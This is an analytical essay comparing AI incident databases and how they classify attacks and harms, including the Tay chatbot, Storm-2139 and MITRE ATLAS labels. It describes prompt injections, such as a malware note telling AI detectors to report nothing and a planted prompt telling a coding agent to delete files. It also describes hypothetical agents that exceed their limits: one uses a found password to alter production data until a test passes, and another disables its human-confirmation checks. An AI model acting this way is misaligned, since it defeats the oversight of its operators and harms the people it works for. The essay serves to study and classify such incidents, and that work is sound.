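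Journalists use counts from these databases to describe trends. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME*, based on AIID data, that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% in a year. The rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, more press interest or more work by the database's editors. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither comparison measures the risk of using AI, which would require data on how much people use it.

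The maintainers mostly accept this criticism. Atherton and McGregor call the AIID a curated archive rather than a census, and they expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They also think it underrepresents harm inside private organizations, which would include attacks that victims don't disclose. The OECD describes its collection as a subset of all incidents and a useful starting point. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data more modestly, to track how media attention shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

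News stories also tend to lack technical detail. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders, such as a model's exact configuration, from facts that nobody can recover because, for example, a customer may have modified the model or an attacker may have destroyed the logs. Mandatory reporting would help with only the first problem. The AIID partly compensates by instructing editors in its guide to prefer publicly available court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures.

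### Tay as Incident 6

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* covers the same chatbot as AML.CS0009 in ATLAS, but the two records overlap surprisingly little.

| Question | AIID | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | Twitter users | No field for this |
| What was the harm? | Racist, misogynist and far-right content, and harmful content about certain religions | Erode AI Model Integrity |
| Who attacked? | No entry | 4chan users |
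| How did they do it? | Only "Twitter users' input", as the bot's data source | Four steps, each with a tactic and a technique |
| What could others do about it? | No countermeasures | Mitigations for each technique |

The AIID covers the aftermath better. Its 28 reports range from the first news stories to a Wikipedia article added in 2020, and they describe Microsoft's apology, Tay's brief and equally embarrassing return, and its more heavily censored successor, Zo. Readers can compare how Microsoft and its critics explained the failure.

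The record also mentions the attack, since several headlines blame trolls, but a reader has to find it in the articles. Software assigned the record searchable labels from an MIT taxonomy, which give the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". Those labels are reasonable from Microsoft's point of view, but anyone who used them to count deliberate attacks would miss one of the best-known examples.

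Editors have since given the record a clearer title, in which Tay "allegedly" posted the abuse, and changed the harmed party to "X (Twitter) users", as the AI Incident Database's *Taybot* page shows. The "allegedly" seems unnecessary, since Microsoft apologized for the tweets and, under the current guide, editors should state admitted events directly. The related entities still don't include 4chan. An editor could arguably add 4chan's users under the current definition of a deployer, though that would list them alongside Microsoft.

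### Storm-2139 and the people in the pictures

Storm-2139 was a network that broke into accounts on generative AI services. According to a Microsoft statement in the AI Incident Database, members used customer credentials that had leaked onto public sites, altered what the services could do, and resold access. They also gave buyers instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. ATLAS records this as AML.CS0057, with Microsoft's service as the target.

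The AI Incident Database's *Incident 955* focuses only partly on the people in the images. The harmed parties it lists include celebrities and victims of deepfake abuse, along with Microsoft, OpenAI, other AI providers and the customers whose accounts the network used. The MIT taxonomy places the case under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which fits the stolen accounts better than the sexual images.

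The sources explain some of this. Two of the six reports are Microsoft statements, and the other four are trade press stories about its legal action. Microsoft withheld the celebrities' names to protect their privacy and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings. That was probably the right decision, but as a result the AIID has much more information about the defendants than about the victims. The record names four alleged members of the network but doesn't include the number of people depicted or how widely the images spread.

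AIM also has an entry, OECD's *Microsoft AI Incidents* (2025). It comes closer to a harm-centered account because it lists reputational harm, psychological harm and violations of rights as harm types. But it lists the affected stakeholders only as "Other", and half of the summary concerns an unrelated outage in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. The AIID would normally exclude such an outage unless it had serious consequences. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) repeats the mistake, combining a way to steal data from Microsoft's assistant with sexual images that another company's chatbot generated.

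The databases also date the case differently. The AIID uses 19 December 2024, when Microsoft filed its lawsuit, and AIM uses 25 February 2025, so a yearly chart would put the case in 2024 or 2025 depending on the database. According to the complaint, quoted in an AIID editor's note, there were fraudulent transmissions from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, and the scheme began even earlier. The AIID's current guide allows lawsuit dates only when nobody can establish when the event happened, so July 2024 looks like the better choice.

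The AIID also suggests similar incidents, based on the wording of its records. For Storm-2139, it suggests defamation by a search engine's autocomplete, a university's exam-monitoring software and a tool that predicts reoffending. None of these involves a break-in. Yet the AIID has a record from May 2024 about "LLMjacking", the theft of access to paid language models. One of the Storm-2139 reports describes that case the same way. The harmed parties in the earlier record are mostly software users and cloud providers, so someone searching for victims of deepfakes would be unlikely to find it.

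## What does attacker-based classification leave out?

ATLAS mainly records research rather than real attacks. In MITRE's July 2026 data file, 50 of the 68 case studies are labeled Exercise and 18 are labeled Incident. The gap doesn't seem to be narrowing. Of the 11 cases that MITRE added in June and July 2026, only Storm-2139 was an Incident.

A collection that depends on published attacks is much better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often they happen, because researchers publish their attacks, while attackers hide theirs and victims often keep quiet. MITRE's confidential channel may hold more real cases.

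### What the 18 incidents look like

Counting techniques across all 68 cases gives a misleading picture of what attackers do. At least 20 of the 50 exercises involve prompt injection, but it appears in only one of the 18 incident summaries. In that incident, someone uploaded a malware prototype containing a message instructing AI malware detectors to report that they had found nothing. The message didn't work when Check Point Research tried it on several models.

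The incidents in MITRE's file fall roughly into seven groups.

| What the attackers did | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted something malicious in software or models that people install | 4 | PyTorch package; models on Hugging Face, a public model repository; Amazon Q coding extension; fake connector for the email service Postmark |
| Got into AI services, computing power or code | 4 | ShadowRay; LLMjacking; Storm-2139; Clearview AI |
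| Fooled an identity check, or sold a tool for doing so | 3 | Shanghai tax fraud; California unemployment fraud; ProKYC deepfake tool |
| Fed a system bad data | 2 | Tay; VirusTotal |
| Used a language model service to run malware | 2 | SesameOp; LAMEHUG |
| Tried to fool security software | 2 | Phishing sites with altered logos; the malware prototype above |
| Copied a model's abilities | 1 | Campaigns against Anthropic's Claude |

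Many of these are familiar crimes in which the target or the tool happened to be an AI system. In the California case, a man obtained fake driver's licenses that combined stolen identities with photos of himself in wigs. He wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity service ID.me compared with the licenses. He collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

Eighteen cases are too few to rank methods, and the sample is biased because security companies found many of them. A hidden instruction that leaks one email may leave no trace that anyone would investigate, so the small number of real prompt injections in ATLAS is weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

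An attack can also be labeled Incident even if it failed. A release of Amazon's coding extension contained an attacker's prompt telling its AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. The phishing sites got past one image model before other parts of the same product flagged them. MITRE's wording of the grade Realized seems to include failed attempts. Readers can use the maturity filter to separate research from real use, but not to find which attacks succeeded.

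*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, has far more real cases than ATLAS. It had 289 entries from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, including 177 from 2026. Its scope is different, because many ATLAS incidents are attacks on AI systems, but ATLAS is also meant to cover attacks that use AI and has only a handful of them. Some of MITRE's material on such attacks is in ATT&CK instead. For example, the MITRE release of October 2026 added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which isn't among the 68 ATLAS cases from July.

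*AI Hacking Incidents* also grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI. Of its 289 attacks, 146 are confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. ATLAS grades techniques rather than events, so its grades don't show how well established a particular case is. The list still comes with a warning that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of the attacks, there was only one independent publisher.

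### Disagreements about the labels

Researchers at Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security found that ChatGPT and similar models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone else to get the same advice. MITRE labels this case, AML.CS0022, an Exercise. Its references include AIID Incident 731, in which, according to the title, developers downloaded hallucinated packages with "potential malware" thousands of times.

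Both labels are defensible, MITRE's because researchers demonstrated the method, and the AIID's because real developers installed packages they shouldn't have trusted. The AIID normally leaves out harmless demonstrations, so its editors would presumably have to argue that the downloads counted as near harm.

MITRE labels the Clearview AI case (AML.CS0006) an Incident, although the only intruders it names were security researchers. Yet it labels the discovery of the exposed OpenClaw control interfaces an Exercise. In both cases, a researcher got into someone else's misconfigured system, apparently without permission.

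Three more exercises in MITRE's file reached live systems or real users:

- A researcher obtained the access key of MathGPT, a public app for solving math problems, and carried out a denial-of-service attack on it.
- Another set up organization accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real companies, and people from those companies asked to join.
- A third published the poisoned OpenClaw skill, and recorded 16 people who downloaded and ran it within eight hours.

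If the label depended on whether the actor was a researcher, Clearview would become an Exercise and the number of incidents would fall to 17. If it depended on whether someone had attacked a live system or real users without permission, these three exercises and the OpenClaw interfaces would probably become incidents, for a total of at least 22. Exercises would still be the large majority, but the number of real attacks in ATLAS depends on how the label is defined.

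Deciding who counts as an attacker can also mean taking a side. In AML.CS0056, MITRE names the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the actors and Claude as the target. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The record's only reference is a post by Anthropic, which makes Claude. MITRE also repeats Anthropic's argument that models copied this way lack safeguards against uses such as bioweapon development. That account may well be accurate, but AIID editors would use "allegedly" in the title. An ATLAS case study has no field for disputed claims, the coder's confidence or a second coder's opinion.

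### Searching harm records for attacks

The AIID may contain attacks that ATLAS lacks. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched it, along with research papers and software repositories, for threats that MITRE had missed. They compiled 93 distinct threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AIID and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. To help compile them, they used a system built on a language model to extract attackers' techniques and the weaknesses they exploit from more than 300 articles.

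The 12 threats suggest that security researchers can learn from records of harm. But the number of threats doesn't show what share of AIID incidents involve attacks, because several incidents can involve the same threat.

Foundjem and colleagues conclude that ATLAS had several gaps, including model theft through commercial language model services, leaks of memorized training data, and jailbreaks that an attacker improves by having the model compare different attempts. Their comparison calls for caution because they may have used an old version of ATLAS. Their list of tactics leaves out Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, which MITRE added in October 2023, and Command and Control, added in April 2024.

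The gap in model stealing also looks narrower than they suggest. Since 2020, ATLAS has included the Berkeley experiment on translation services, in which the researchers first copied the commercial models by querying them. Its vocabulary therefore already covered the method, even if nobody had recorded a case involving a large language model. MITRE added the campaigns against Claude in March 2026.

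Another problem is that Foundjem and colleagues describe their ATLAS material as "real-world incidents". Judging by the creation dates in MITRE's file, only 14 of the cases now labeled Incident existed at the end of 2025. One incident can involve several threats, but some of the 26 probably came from exercises. This affects their findings about what attackers target. They list GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, among the most targeted models (and wrongly call it a convolutional neural network). The ATLAS case about GPT-2 is an exercise in which Brown University researchers rebuilt the model from public information, without breaking into anything.

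MITRE has since expanded its coverage of AI agents, where the gap was more important. In October 2025 it added a tactic called Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one system to another. MITRE notes in the definition that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The July 2026 file also marks which techniques apply to agents, so a team that runs an agent can skip the rest.

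### Incidents without an attacker

Adding techniques to ATLAS wouldn't help classify events that have no attacker. All 16 tactic definitions in MITRE's file begin with the words "The adversary is". In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities' own discriminatory algorithm harmed families without anyone breaking in or poisoning the data, so a person coding the incident would have no first step to record. ATLAS has codes for financial harm and harm to users, but they describe the result of an attack.

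Malfunctions raise the same problem. MITRE defines the tactic Impact as damage that an adversary tries to do to AI systems and data, so the tactic does not cover damage done by a system itself, such as when a robot injures a worker because its software misjudges a distance.

This is a sensible limit for a security team, since the skills for catching an intruder aren't much use for finding a biased fraud model. It only becomes a problem when people treat ATLAS as a general list of AI incidents. A company with no ATLAS-style incidents could still have a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their sex.

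AI agents that exceed their instructions are harder to classify because their actions can look exactly like an attack, as they did in the 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The US government now has a name for this kind of event. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) The three agencies define an "SI control incident" by two conditions:

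- One or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed.
- Those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organization. Another category covers near misses, which could foreseeably have become control incidents.

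The first condition excludes the attacks that ATLAS covers. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent's actions as instructed if it follows instructions hidden in a web page, and they treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way. If an operator orders an agent to break into a bank, that isn't a control incident either, because the operator is the attacker and the agent did as it was told.

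The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone telling it to. But an agent that makes payments or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

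Some failures fall outside both ATLAS and the new definition. Suppose a coding agent has permission to delete old databases and deletes the wrong one. That could be a disaster for the company, but the agent arguably didn't compromise any control. The incident would fit better in the AIID, if the damage was serious enough.

The AIID can't cover everything that ATLAS leaves out, however. If an agent gets around a restriction during a test and harms nobody, there is no attacker for MITRE to record, and the incident may not have come close enough to harm for AIID editors to accept it. Developers would still want to know about it, because the same behavior could do damage once customers are using the agent.

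Classifying these events also requires evidence that may not exist at first. If an agent turns off its requests for human confirmation, someone has to check whether a hidden instruction caused it to. Until then, the log entries could be consistent with either an attack or a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and keeping evidence among their ten practices, which should help, but a reporting form still needs an option for "unknown".

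### Can ATLAS describe what an agent does by itself?

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a failing software test. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to a production server, and changes data until the test passes. A security analyst could describe this quite well with ATLAS tactics such as Credential Access and Lateral Movement, but those labels may not be appropriate when nobody was attacking.

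The practical argument for doing so is that many defenses don't depend on intent. Keeping the password out of the file would have stopped both a criminal and the overeager agent. In July 2026 MITRE added a countermeasure that calls for timeouts, cost ceilings and circuit breakers to stop a single workload from using up shared resources, and these would also work on a runaway agent. NIST, NSA and CISA also borrow heavily from ordinary cybersecurity, recommending limits on an agent's access to what its task requires and blocks on ways for it to persist or communicate without authorization.

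The way security teams treat employees offers a precedent. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) maintains a collection of techniques used by insiders, who have legitimate access to the systems they misuse. Many of these techniques, such as zipping files, are usually harmless. The Center therefore adds observable facts about the person to the list of techniques, and in 2026 it planned to work out which circumstances distinguish malicious uses from innocent ones. Like an insider, an agent has legitimate access, and an action that is routine in one task may be alarming in another.

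The main argument against using ATLAS is that each tactic is defined by an aim. MITRE defines Credential Access as trying to steal account names and passwords, but the agent in the example was trying to pass a test. The coder can't easily avoid this problem by recording only the technique, because most techniques are tied to a fixed tactic, so naming the method usually means asserting a motive too. This matters more for AI agents than for human intruders, because investigators often most want to find out whether the agent sought access for its own sake or stumbled into it while pursuing an assigned goal.

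Using the same codes would also make the statistics harder to interpret. If agents' unprompted actions counted toward the grade Realized, a defender could no longer tell from the grade whether criminals were using the method. Some of the remedies also differ. Clearer instructions about the limits of a task, which the US guidance recommends, might have stopped the agent in the example but would not stop a thief.

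The practical argument seems stronger for techniques than for tactics. A record could use ATLAS techniques to describe an agent's actions, leave the tactic blank, and add a field for who directed the actions: an adversary, the operator, nobody or unknown. Analysts could then search for every case where an agent used a stored password and still separate attacks from control incidents. MITRE would have to change its case study format, which currently includes a tactic for each step.

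### Linking the records

Merging the existing collections into one database, with fields for the attacker, the harm and the fault, would require a single rule for what counts as one incident. The collections disagree about that for good reasons. For example, it makes sense to treat ShadowRay as one case when studying how the attackers got in, but someone studying the damage might want a separate record for each company they stole from.

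MITRE and the AIID also have different standards of evidence. A demonstration that harmed nobody can be very informative for MITRE, while the AIID can make good use of a lawsuit even if nobody knows how the system worked. A combined form would leave half the fields empty in both cases, and users might think an empty attacker field means there was no attacker.

Links would avoid most of this, but only four of the 68 case studies in MITRE's file cite an AIID incident: Tay, the hallucinated packages, LLMjacking and ProKYC. The Storm-2139 record doesn't cite one, so a security analyst who reads it isn't directed to the AIID's longer list of harmed parties.

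The four existing links also appear only as items in a list of references, next to blog posts and news articles, with no indication of how the two records are related. The link for Tay leads to a record of the same event, whereas the link for hallucinated packages connects a research demonstration to a report of thousands of downloads. Software that treated both links as duplicates would merge an Exercise with an incident. A short label on each link, such as "same event", "same campaign" or "demonstrates the method", would prevent this and would take little work to add.

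Links could also help people find attacks. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 31 of the 289 attacks are known only through an incident database, so someone who looked only at security companies' reports would have missed them.
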